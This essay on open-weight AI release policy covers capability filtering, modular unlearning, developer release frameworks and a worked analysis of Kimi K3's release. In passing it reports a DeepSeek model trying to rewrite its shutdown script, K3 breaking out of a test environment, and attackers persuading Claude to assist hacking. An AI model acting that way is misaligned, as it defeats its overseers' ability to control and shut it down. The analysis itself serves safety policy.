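In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the model's trial-and-error training exercises, but kept general coding. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the reductions scored 90.5%. The reduced version failed twice as often but still beat its predecessor, so publishing it would give attackers a better open model than they had. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish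 weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would keep its open models behind the strongest models in existence, including closed ones, but would still let Moonshot raise the level of open models.

Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, reports that the model's training covered defensive work, such as identifying and fixing software flaws, but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in hacking, and judged that it couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biology. The company promised to release the weights and a safety report later.

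Filtering out cybersecurity data also makes a model less useful to defenders. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists reverse engineering and penetration testing among the excluded subjects. Security teams use reverse engineering to work out what a hostile program does, and penetration testing to find weaknesses in their own networks. The open-weight model that helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack might have been little use if it had never learned to analyse exploits. Tencent also kept the model's ability to find flaws, which attackers can misuse.

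#### Modular training

Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have tried to make such abilities removable. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons, or module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the model as usual. When virology text comes up, the model uses its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training mostly or wholly freezes the general weights $\theta_g$ and changes the virology module $\theta_v$:

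$$\theta_v' = \theta_v - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_v} L, \qquad \theta_g' = \theta_g$$

Virology knowledge then collects in the module, and the developer can delete that module after training. With four modules, one training run can yield $2^4 = 16$ versions. A developer could publish the version with no modules and give the full model to vetted laboratories. It would have to guard the modules as closely as a whole model, because anyone who obtained a module could add it to the published weights.

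The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, treating virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code as the sensitive subjects. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as never training on it, and the subject was about as hard to restore as in a filtered model. In a third experiment, this held for virology at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the training text had no subject labels, GRAM separated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did. A simpler method, which adds removable parts to a filtered model afterwards, did about as well in the main tests.

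Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and says no production model uses it. The tests measured how well models predict text, and the researchers haven't shown that the results carry over to real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Dario Amodei nevertheless cited the research on Anthropic's website in July as a possible way to make open weights safer. Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio went further in the Wall Street Journal, arguing that America should build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove the dangerous abilities before release. If the method worked at a scale hundreds of times larger than anyone has tested, most of the argument that open weights spread power would still apply to such a model.

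### Checking the developer's claim

AE Studio argues that deleting a module lets outsiders verify that a capability is absent. They can see that the file contains no such module, but they still have to test the model to find out whether some of the knowledge ended up in the general weights.

Published weights make that testing easier than with a closed model. But outsiders usually lack the unreduced version, so nobody outside Moonshot can repeat its comparison of 81.0% with 90.5%. They also lack the training data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. A failed attempt to restore an ability shows only that those testers couldn't do it with that budget.

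A regulator could ask for both versions in confidence and let independent testers spend a fixed budget on restoring what the developer removed. The restored scores and the amounts spent could then be compared across developers. For open weights, $c_M$ in the marginal-risk formula should be the restored score. Moonshot's 81.0% is the score for K3.1 Pro before any such restoration, and an attacker who restored the lost skill might get close to 90.5%.

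The table below compares each option with full, immediate release of the developer's best model, assuming that filtering removes sensitive biology and that the reduced model is weaker at offensive hacking.

| Argument | Smaller model | Older model | Filtered model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Covers only studies of the small model | Strong, but checks of internals have to wait | Covers only claims about the filtered version | Covers only claims about the reduced version |
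| Privacy | Strong, and on cheaper hardware | Strong for those who can run it | Strong, except for some biomedical work | Strong, except for some security work |
| Lock-in | Partial, since the fallback is weaker | Strong if the delay is short | Strong outside the removed field | Strong outside security |
| Innovation | Strong for everyday products | Strong, except for products that need the frontier | Strong outside biology | Strong, except for security tools |
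| Outside research | Good for developing methods | Good, but findings come late | Good, except for studying the removed ability | Good, except for studying the weakened ability |
| Defence | Weak against strong attackers | Partial, and weaker the longer the delay | Strong in cybersecurity, weak in biology | Partial, since defenders lose some of the same skills |
| Spread of power | Weak | Partial, and weaker the longer the delay | Mostly kept | Mostly kept, but the developer alone has the full hacking skills |
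| Futility | Strong, since many rivals can build small models | Strong once a rival has published an equal | Supports filtering only until a rival publishes an unfiltered equal | Supports reduction only until a rival publishes an unreduced equal |
| Adaptation | Lets society learn from milder misuse | Gives defenders time, if they use it | Gives biological defences time until somebody restores the knowledge | Gives defenders time, but with a weaker tool |

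## Where advocates of openness draw the line

Meta and Moonshot both argue for open weights, but both held something back in 2026. Both already limit openness, and the dispute is over where to set the limit. A developer can withhold a model that reaches some fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, or one that is too far ahead of what people can already download. Or it can keep publishing until somebody shows that open models have caused serious harm.

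### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop opening its models if there were a "qualitative change" in what they could do and opening them no longer seemed responsible. He didn't say how Meta would recognise the change. In a July 2024 essay, he was clearer about what should not stop a release. He argued that anyone assessing a model should start by asking whether it helps people do more harm than they could with information they can quickly find on Google. This is a marginal-risk test with a search engine as the baseline.

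Zuckerberg also gave a reason to think the limit was far off. If everyone had models of a similar generation, he wrote, governments and large institutions could keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power. This makes sense for spam, since a platform can run more copies of a model than a spammer can, but less sense for a pathogen, because extra copies don't shorten the time a factory needs to make a vaccine.

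Meta replaced the "qualitative change" with written risk levels in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates version 1.1 to 14 July 2025. Meta starts with possible catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, identifies threat scenarios that could lead to them, and judges how much the model would help someone carry out each scenario.

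| Level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help towards any scenario | May release it |
| High | Gives significant help but doesn't make a scenario possible | Keeps it inside the company until safeguards bring it down to moderate |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta can't prevent this in the planned release | Stops development |

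Meta's framework covers both open and closed releases, but Meta can count fewer safeguards when it publishes a model's weights. A filter on its servers can lower a hosted model's risk to moderate, but it doesn't affect downloaded copies. The framework rates a model's risk as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, so the rating depends partly on what other companies have released. If a rival's open model already makes a scenario possible, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it.

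On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a public memo that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In his August 2026 essay, he gave an independent board a role in the criteria for release. That could take part of the decision away from him, but a board that can block a release is a much stronger check than one that only comments on the criteria beforehand. Since 2024, Meta has also broadened its stated reasons for holding models back, with Alexandr Wang now citing performance as well as security.

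### OpenAI

OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. It then required the larger model to stay below the High level of its Preparedness Framework even after a skilled adversary had retrained it to be as dangerous as possible. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The model met this condition, and a comparison with other open models also favoured publishing.

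This condition constrained OpenAI in practice. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, the company had decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It could therefore publish gpt-oss only because the model was weaker than its best systems. Unless OpenAI finds safeguards that survive retraining, the same condition keeps the weights of its leading models private.

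OpenAI has some discretion over the High level. In the April 2025 version of its framework, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the overall risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. OpenAI also applies the limit itself. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can overrule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends ending that power and making the levels measurable and enforceable from outside the company.

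The institute also asks OpenAI to align its positions on public policy with its safety commitments. For example, OpenAI signed the open letter of July 2026, whose signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but name no level at which a developer should stop. OpenAI's own condition for gpt-oss was much stricter. That condition doesn't contradict the letter, but a legislator who read only the letter would not learn that OpenAI had such a limit.

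### DeepSeek

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which included a more detailed rule for open weights than Meta or OpenAI had offered. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had promised in December 2024 to look for severe threats in their models and to be transparent about what the models could do. But when DeepSeek released V3.2 a year later, the document that came with it did not mention safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have kept its results private, since a source told the South China Morning Post that the company did run such tests internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*).

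As late as July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that the company opened even its strongest models. *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a report in the Russian newspaper AiF, contrasts this with DeepSeek's new policy, which allows it to keep a model's weights private.

In a speech that same month, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, then for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traced this pairing of goals to 2014 and concluded that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance them. In September a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get round their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The draft export controls on hacking tools followed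 in October.

#### How the levels work

DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception) and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. If $c_M$ is the new model's ability in one of these areas, $c_O$ that of the best open model and $c_F$ that of the best closed one, the levels are

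$$
\text{L1}: c_M < c_O \qquad \text{L2}: c_O \le c_M < c_F \qquad \text{L3}: c_M \ge c_F
$$

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) sets out what each level requires before DeepSeek may publish the weights:

| Level | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | A red-line analysis, meaning a check of how close the model comes to risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable; measures to reduce the risk; tests without safety filters; consideration of a phased release; approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
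| L3 | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin below the critical level; approval by the ethics committee |

Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of general ability, so a developer that looked only at the index might have treated it as a frontier model in everything. In the simulated network attack, however, it came between the best earlier open model and the best closed ones, which would put it at L2 in cyberattack under DeepSeek's policy, although that policy doesn't bind K3's developer, Moonshot. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that overall rankings don't decide the level. A model that trails in general ability can still lead in biology, and overlooking that would be more dangerous than overrating K3.

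Publishing a model's weights and offering the model through DeepSeek's website or API need separate approvals. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek may therefore sell access to a model without letting outsiders download it, though it hasn't yet closed any particular model. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can also delay the release, publish a different version or limit some abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

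DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the safety filters on its servers. People who download the weights get the model without those filters. About a week before DeepSeek published this testing policy, Concordia AI, a safety organisation, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

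People who download a model can also retrain it. OpenAI tested for this when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, whereas ChinaTechNews describes only the removal of the outer filters from DeepSeek's models. Retraining also affects another part of DeepSeek's policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) explains that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that can deceive and tends to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model, because the developer controls its tendencies, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can change the tendencies of an open model, so it is safer to judge open weights by what the model can do.

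The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that test models independent of the teams that release them. The documentation for each future model will state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it decided to publish.

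#### What the red lines have to do

DeepSeek's levels handle baseline drift better than a simple comparison with the best open model would. An L1 model is weaker than the best open model in the relevant area, so releasing it can't raise the baseline there. Only L2 and L3 releases can, and both require a red-line analysis. If the red lines don't move, a long series of small advances will eventually reach one.

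The policy therefore depends on where the red lines are. DeepSeek wrote that they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, and it set no fixed numbers. Its risk categories draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Judgement is probably unavoidable in a field with few agreed measurements, but it lets the experts move a red line when a model reaches it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

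### Permission until the evidence changes

Other advocates would let developers publish model weights unless someone can show a good reason to stop them. The US government took roughly this position in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report, which President Biden had requested in his executive order on AI, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

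The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with indicators of danger, and restrict access or take other measures if the evidence warranted it. It compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology, and advised officials to track how long new capabilities take to pass from closed models to open ones, a delay that corresponds to the adaptation window.

Federal policy has changed direction since then but has still not restricted open releases. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule on the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would do little when anyone could download a better model. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order that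 month and abandoned the export rule in May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and treated release as the developer's decision.

Washington's 2026 measures targeted two closed models and Chinese access to computing, not the release of weights. Part of the NTIA's programme exists, since CAISI tests some open models and publishes the results, as it did for K3. But no federal official has said which results would lead to a restriction.

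Independent writers have offered other versions of permission by default. The AI Frontiers commentary rejects precautionary limits, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions. Scott Alexander is willing to wait for demonstrated harm, and expects a ban after a first small AI-assisted attack.

Ryan Greenblatt considers how the balance of lives lost and saved would change with a model's capability, so a first attack alone would not decide his position on open weights.

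As a trigger for restricting open weights, demonstrated harm is the easiest to recognise and the hardest to evade, because nobody has to agree on a test or trust a company's safety margin. Restrictions also take less political effort after an attack. But the first demonstration may be the attack that the trigger should have prevented.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's stated limit on openness resembles OpenAI's, although the company is often counted among the opponents of open weights. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, supports open models without dangerous capabilities and wants safety tests to be compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss voluntarily.

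However, the same test can give different results for open and closed models, depending on what the testers count as part of the model. Suppose two models can both write working exploits, but one is hosted behind a filter that blocks 99% of such requests and the other is published. If the test covers the whole service, the hosted model passes and the published one fails. If the test excludes filters, both fail, and Anthropic might be unable to sell its best model, so nobody in the industry is likely to propose testing that way.

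A test that counts filters is therefore stricter on open models. This is reasonable because a published model lacks the filter, and DeepSeek makes the same distinction by approving hosted and open releases separately. But advocates of openness fairly reply that filters on hosted models fail too, as groups showed in 2026 by persuading Claude to help with hacking. The tests should credit a filter according to how often it stops determined attackers, which may be much less often than its developer reports.

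Amodei's proposal also leaves open how a regulator would choose the level of capability that triggers a test. A limit based on computing power would be easy to apply but would miss small, specialised models, such as those trained on proteins. A limit based on capability would require some preliminary testing to identify which models need the full test.

### The limits side by side

| Who | What would stop a release | Kind of trigger | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
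|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, framework of 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack, if safeguards can't reduce it | Absolute capability, partly relative at the critical level | Meta's leadership; the 2026 essay adds an independent board | The levels, in words |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | A retrained version that reaches High; OpenAI also weighed the advance over other open models | Absolute and relative capability | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its safety group | Test methods and results |
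| DeepSeek, policy of 2026 | At L2, failing the red-line analysis or lacking approval; at L3, having no documented margin | Relative capability, then absolute | A committee drawn from DeepSeek's own teams | A statement of risks and reasons for each model |
| Signatories of the July 2026 letter | No stated level | None | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses |
| NTIA, 2024 | Evidence that the added risk justifies restriction | Evidence of harm or risk | The federal government | Whatever officials publish |
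| Alexander | A first small AI-assisted attack | Demonstrated harm | Governments, under public pressure | The attack |
| Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities found in compulsory tests | Absolute capability | Whoever the law appoints | Whatever the law requires |

The advocates who build models have all moved towards limits based on capability. Limits based on harm, or with no stated threshold, come from people and groups that don't have to make the release decision, or from companies signing jointly.

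### Where the limits are weak

#### Rivals can move a relative trigger

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that averages 29 steps in the simulated network attack, and the best closed model averages 28.5. DeepSeek's model is at L3, so the company needs a documented margin to publish it. If another company then starts selling a closed model that averages 31 steps, DeepSeek's model drops to L2, even though neither its weights nor the hospital networks an attacker might use them on have changed.

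Relaxing the rule here makes some sense, because defenders may have had time to prepare for a 29-step model. But the drop to L2 happens as soon as the closed model appears, whether or not they have prepared.

DeepSeek also has to decide which closed models to count. ChinaTechNews describes the benchmark as the leading closed models available to customers through an API, while the Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes it as the global frontier in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The two definitions differ when a developer restricts its best system to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If DeepSeek leaves such systems out, $c_F$ is lower and more of its models reach L3, which makes the policy stricter. If it includes them, it probably has to rely on the scores their developers publish, because it can't test them itself.

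The comparison with open models understates the risk of some L1 models, which are weaker than the best open model. K3 needs data-centre hardware. A model that is slightly worse at hacking but runs on a laptop would be L1, yet it would give that ability to many people who can't run K3. Price matters for the same reason. DeepSeek could fix this by comparing each model with the best open one that runs on similar hardware at a similar price.

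Relative triggers also appear outside release policies. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, based on the EU's code of practice for AI, that applies certain protections for unreleased weights only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. Like the American export rule, this makes sense for protecting weights from theft, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to publish them, because each open release that raises the baseline also loosens the rule for the next developer.

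An absolute limit is harder to move than a relative one, but it is more likely to be set at the wrong level. A level that OpenAI chose in April 2025 may be too strict once hospitals have better defences, or too lax if someone finds a cheap way to make a pathogen. Developers should revise an absolute limit when the defences change, and explain why. If they revise it because a competitor has crossed it, it becomes a relative limit.

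#### Nobody outside can check a private margin

DeepSeek has to document an L3 model's safety margin internally but doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. Its statement for each model will give the risks it assessed and its reasons. Without the scores and the number of tests behind them, outsiders can't tell a wide margin from a lucky result.

Suppose the red line is a 25% chance that the model completes the simulated attack without help. Testers run the attack $n$ times and see $k$ successes. If the model's true success rate were exactly at the red line, the chance of seeing $k$ successes or fewer would be

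$$
P = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.25^{\,i}\; 0.75^{\,n-i}
$$

K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, a rate of 10%, against a red line of 25%. With $n = 10$ and $k = 1$, $P$ is about 24%, so a model right on the red line would complete the attack at most once in almost a quarter of such tests. With five successes in 50 attempts, the measured rate is still 10%, but $P$ falls to 0.7%. The strength of the evidence for a "documented margin" therefore depends on the number of attempts.

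An open release needs a wider margin than a hosted one, since the developer can't withdraw it. If better tools and further training raise a published model's score by $g$ a month, a margin $m$ lasts $m/g$ months. If the red line is 25 steps and the model averages 19, a gain of half a step a month uses up the margin in a year. The developer of a hosted model could respond by adding a filter, but DeepSeek would have had to allow for the gain before publishing.

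Chinese developers have rarely published safety results. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek's promised statements would improve on that record. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, since a precise account of which biology tests a model nearly passed could help someone train it the rest of the way. But DeepSeek could safely publish the number of attempts, the retraining budget and the size of the margin, or show the full analysis to an outside evaluator in confidence.

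Laws may eventually give these documents more force. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria because new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. Developers that sign the EU's code must base the decision to release a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. A regulator can hold a company to its own levels only if they are specific enough to show when the company has violated them, and "sufficient margin" is too vague for that.

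#### Commercial motives run both ways

Companies can profit from openness and from limits on it. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg explained that Meta, unlike closed providers, didn't rely on selling access to models, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. By August 2026 he was planning to charge users for computing through an auction, and Meta had started keeping its best model closed. The safety concerns may be genuine, but they emerged at about the same time as a commercial reason to limit openness.

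DeepSeek built its reputation on downloadable models, and being known for openness wins customers who don't want to depend on one supplier. If it starts withholding its strongest models, companies that want them will have to use its servers, as Inc. Russia points out, unless they switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot or others. An L3 decision would lose DeepSeek some goodwill but might earn it revenue. Liu doubts that companies will keep self-imposed safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests, and this doubt applies equally to promises of openness.

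Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and gain when open rivals face restrictions, an accusation David Sacks and others made against Anthropic in July. But both companies have also accepted delays. Liu reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. These delays don't prove that either company's position on open weights is disinterested, but they make it harder to argue that its safety concerns are only a pretext.

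A more useful check is whether a company that withholds a model's weights also withholds the hosted version. If it does, it gives up revenue, which makes its claim that the model is dangerous easier to believe. If it sells access the next day, withholding the weights cost it little, and the safety argument depends entirely on how well its filters work. That can still be a good argument, and the company can support it by publishing how often attackers get past the filters.

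## A release decision worked through with numbers

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights on 27 July 2026. Outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still hold the weights back, so there are test results for a real release decision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made numerical estimates for a harder, hypothetical case, in which an open model significantly helps amateurs make biological weapons.

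### How good K3 was

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, scored K3 at 57 on its index of general ability. That put it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, scored 51.

K3's position varied a lot from task to task. The table's first row is Artificial Analysis's test of professional work by AI agents, which ranks models by Elo points, as in chess. The second is the simulated network attack run by UK AISI and CAISI, and the third is the exploit-writing test from the same assessment, with percentages as The Decoder reported them.

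| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models | Share of the distance K3 covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (Elo points) | 1,514 | 1,668 | 1,760 | 63% |
| Network attack (average step out of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 | 34% |
| Writing exploits | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% | 15% |

The last column divides K3's gain over GLM-5.2 by the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models. The scales differ, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but K3 closed much more of the gap in office work than in hacking. By the standard Elo formula, a judge would prefer K3's work to GLM-5.2's about 71% of the time and to Fable 5's about 37%.

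Other results were just as uneven. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, an article in The Decoder, reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some closed models solved close to 90%.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests by Irregular, a security company that ran K3 on its own machines. K3 became the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. None of the models Irregular had publicly evaluated could do so at the end of 2025. Closed models began to in early 2026, so K3 was a few months behind them. K3 solved none of the tasks in a harder set that requires finding new flaws in real software.

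Estimates of its overall lag are similar. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated at least four months and probably six, and relayed Greenblatt's estimate of about eight.

### What the nine arguments were worth

K3 was most valuable for professional work. Harvey built its legal model on it within weeks, which supports the innovation argument. But K3 was expensive for an open model. Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $0.94 per task, against $0.32 for GLM-5.2, so a customer should have chosen K3 only if its better answer was worth another 62 cents. That difference is negligible for a law firm reviewing a merger but too much for a shop sorting invoices. On a set of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

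The argument that open weights spread power also rests on this advance in office work, which made K3 a better fallback than GLM-5.2 for customers facing a price rise. On the general index, Opus 4.8 scored about the same as K3 and cost $1.80 per task, almost twice as much as K3. K3 was a more credible alternative to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5, but it did not change who owns the chips.

K3's value as protection against lock-in depended on the customer's other options. If the US government had cut off every American model in August, a European ministry with K3 would have fallen back to a model roughly as capable as Opus 4.8. A firm that could move from Anthropic to OpenAI gained almost no protection from K3.

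K3's release improved privacy for very few users. A server with eight of the 141-gigabyte chips used in the K3 deployment report has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.2 fits on it, because its 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each, but K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits. A hospital with one such server therefore gained no privacy from the release.

Reproducibility was a modest but lasting benefit. In November 2026, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduced a family of open models, used K3 as a reference in its safety evaluation. Each model answered 88 sets of English safety tasks, which gave 16,458 scored samples, and K3 also ran on the paper's 311 agent tasks. Anyone with the hardware will be able to repeat K3's part of that comparison for years to come.

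Outside safety researchers gained a strong model they can study without permission. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access from closed providers than those who study defence. K3's behaviour is also worth studying, since Ding and Anderson report that it broke out of a test environment from the UK institute, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. The model's size limits how many laboratories can follow this up.

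The defence argument for releasing K3 was weak. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in. K3 would have done such work better, but attackers who relied on open models got the same improvement.

The futility argument was nearly correct about hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and by October Epoch AI ranked it the strongest open model in cyber capabilities. Withholding K3 would therefore have slowed attackers by five weeks at most, unless K3's release was a reason for Z.ai to publish. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica made the same argument more generally, telling Hall that restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

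Defenders had little time to adapt. British and American testers published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and few organisations patch anything that quickly. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued that week that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage and that people should use the time to prepare for ones that would be. K3 did provide a warning of such models, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model.

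On these results, publishing K3 was defensible. The benefits were real but narrow, and the added hacking risk was modest and short-lived. Biology could overturn this verdict, because the published results barely cover it. thezvi noted the lack of standard biology tests for open models, and saw no sign of biology safeguards in K3. The only relevant score came from GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgement in computational biology, where K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. Analysing genetic data is very different from growing a virus, so this doesn't show that K3 could help a terrorist. But a developer using DeepSeek's levels would have had to test K3 before assigning it a level for biology.

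### Greenblatt's estimate for a biological threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of a model with that ability would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards. The assumption of good safeguards looks safer for biology than for hacking, since Fable 5 passes even simple biology questions to a weaker model.

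Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a large pandemic. Greenblatt put the toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million and thought such open models would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Multiplying the two gives

$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}$$

which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000 with 30 million deaths per pandemic, the added chance has to be about 0.33% a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years rather than every 1,000. That is a generous reading of "somewhat more".

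Greenblatt's total could also come from a higher average death toll per pandemic. He says the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the average. If nine out of ten such pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million, the average would be 100 million, and a 0.1% chance would give his total of 100,000 expected deaths. He may have had something like this in mind, but he doesn't show the step, so 30,000 and 100,000 are both reasonable starting points.

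He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For the ordinary benefits to be that large, publishing the weights instead of selling access to the same model would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1%, which he doubted it could do. With the lower death total, the cost is $30 billion to $300 billion.

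#### Changing the inputs

The table varies the estimate in ways that advocates of openness usually suggest. The first column of figures gives the yearly deaths from publishing compared with permanent withholding, as in Greenblatt's estimate. The next two assume that a rival would publish an equally capable model after four or seven months anyway, so withholding prevents only the deaths before then.

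| Assumption | Deaths a year | Prevented by a 4-month delay | Prevented by a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's total | 100,000 | 33,300 | 58,300 |
| Greenblatt's stated inputs | 30,000 | 10,000 | 17,500 |
| His total, with filtering that halves the risk | 50,000 | 16,700 | 29,200 |
| His total, with filtering that cuts it to a third | 33,300 | 11,100 | 19,400 |
| His total, with a tenth as many capable attackers | 10,000 | 3,300 | 5,800 |
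| His stated inputs, risk cut to a third, a tenth as many attackers | 1,000 | 330 | 580 |

As in the value-of-delay formula, the lag scales the deaths and the lost benefits by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether the developer should release the weights.

Greenblatt himself suggested filtering. He guessed that removing virology from the training data, or making the model unlearn it, would lower the risk only two- or threefold, because a determined terrorist could fine-tune the knowledge back in. He expected more from screening orders for synthetic DNA, with serious checks on who is buying. Screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, and it works whether or not anyone publishes a model.

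The number of capable attackers is the least certain input. The yearly chance of a pandemic is the number of serious attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. A 0.33% yearly chance could mean one attempt every three years with a 1% chance of success. If attempts come once every 30 years with the same chance of success, the yearly chance and the estimates based on it fall tenfold.

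There is some reason to think they are that rare. A reader of Greenblatt's essay pointed to a contest in which Bruce Schneier collected ideas for cheap, devastating attacks, and noted that terrorists don't seem to use them. Scott Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that common agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale to mass killing. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that his low probabilities require only a handful of slightly competent attempts. He also worried that one famous incident could inspire imitators, as happens with mass shootings in the United States, which would raise the number. Another reader thought 0.1% was already too low.

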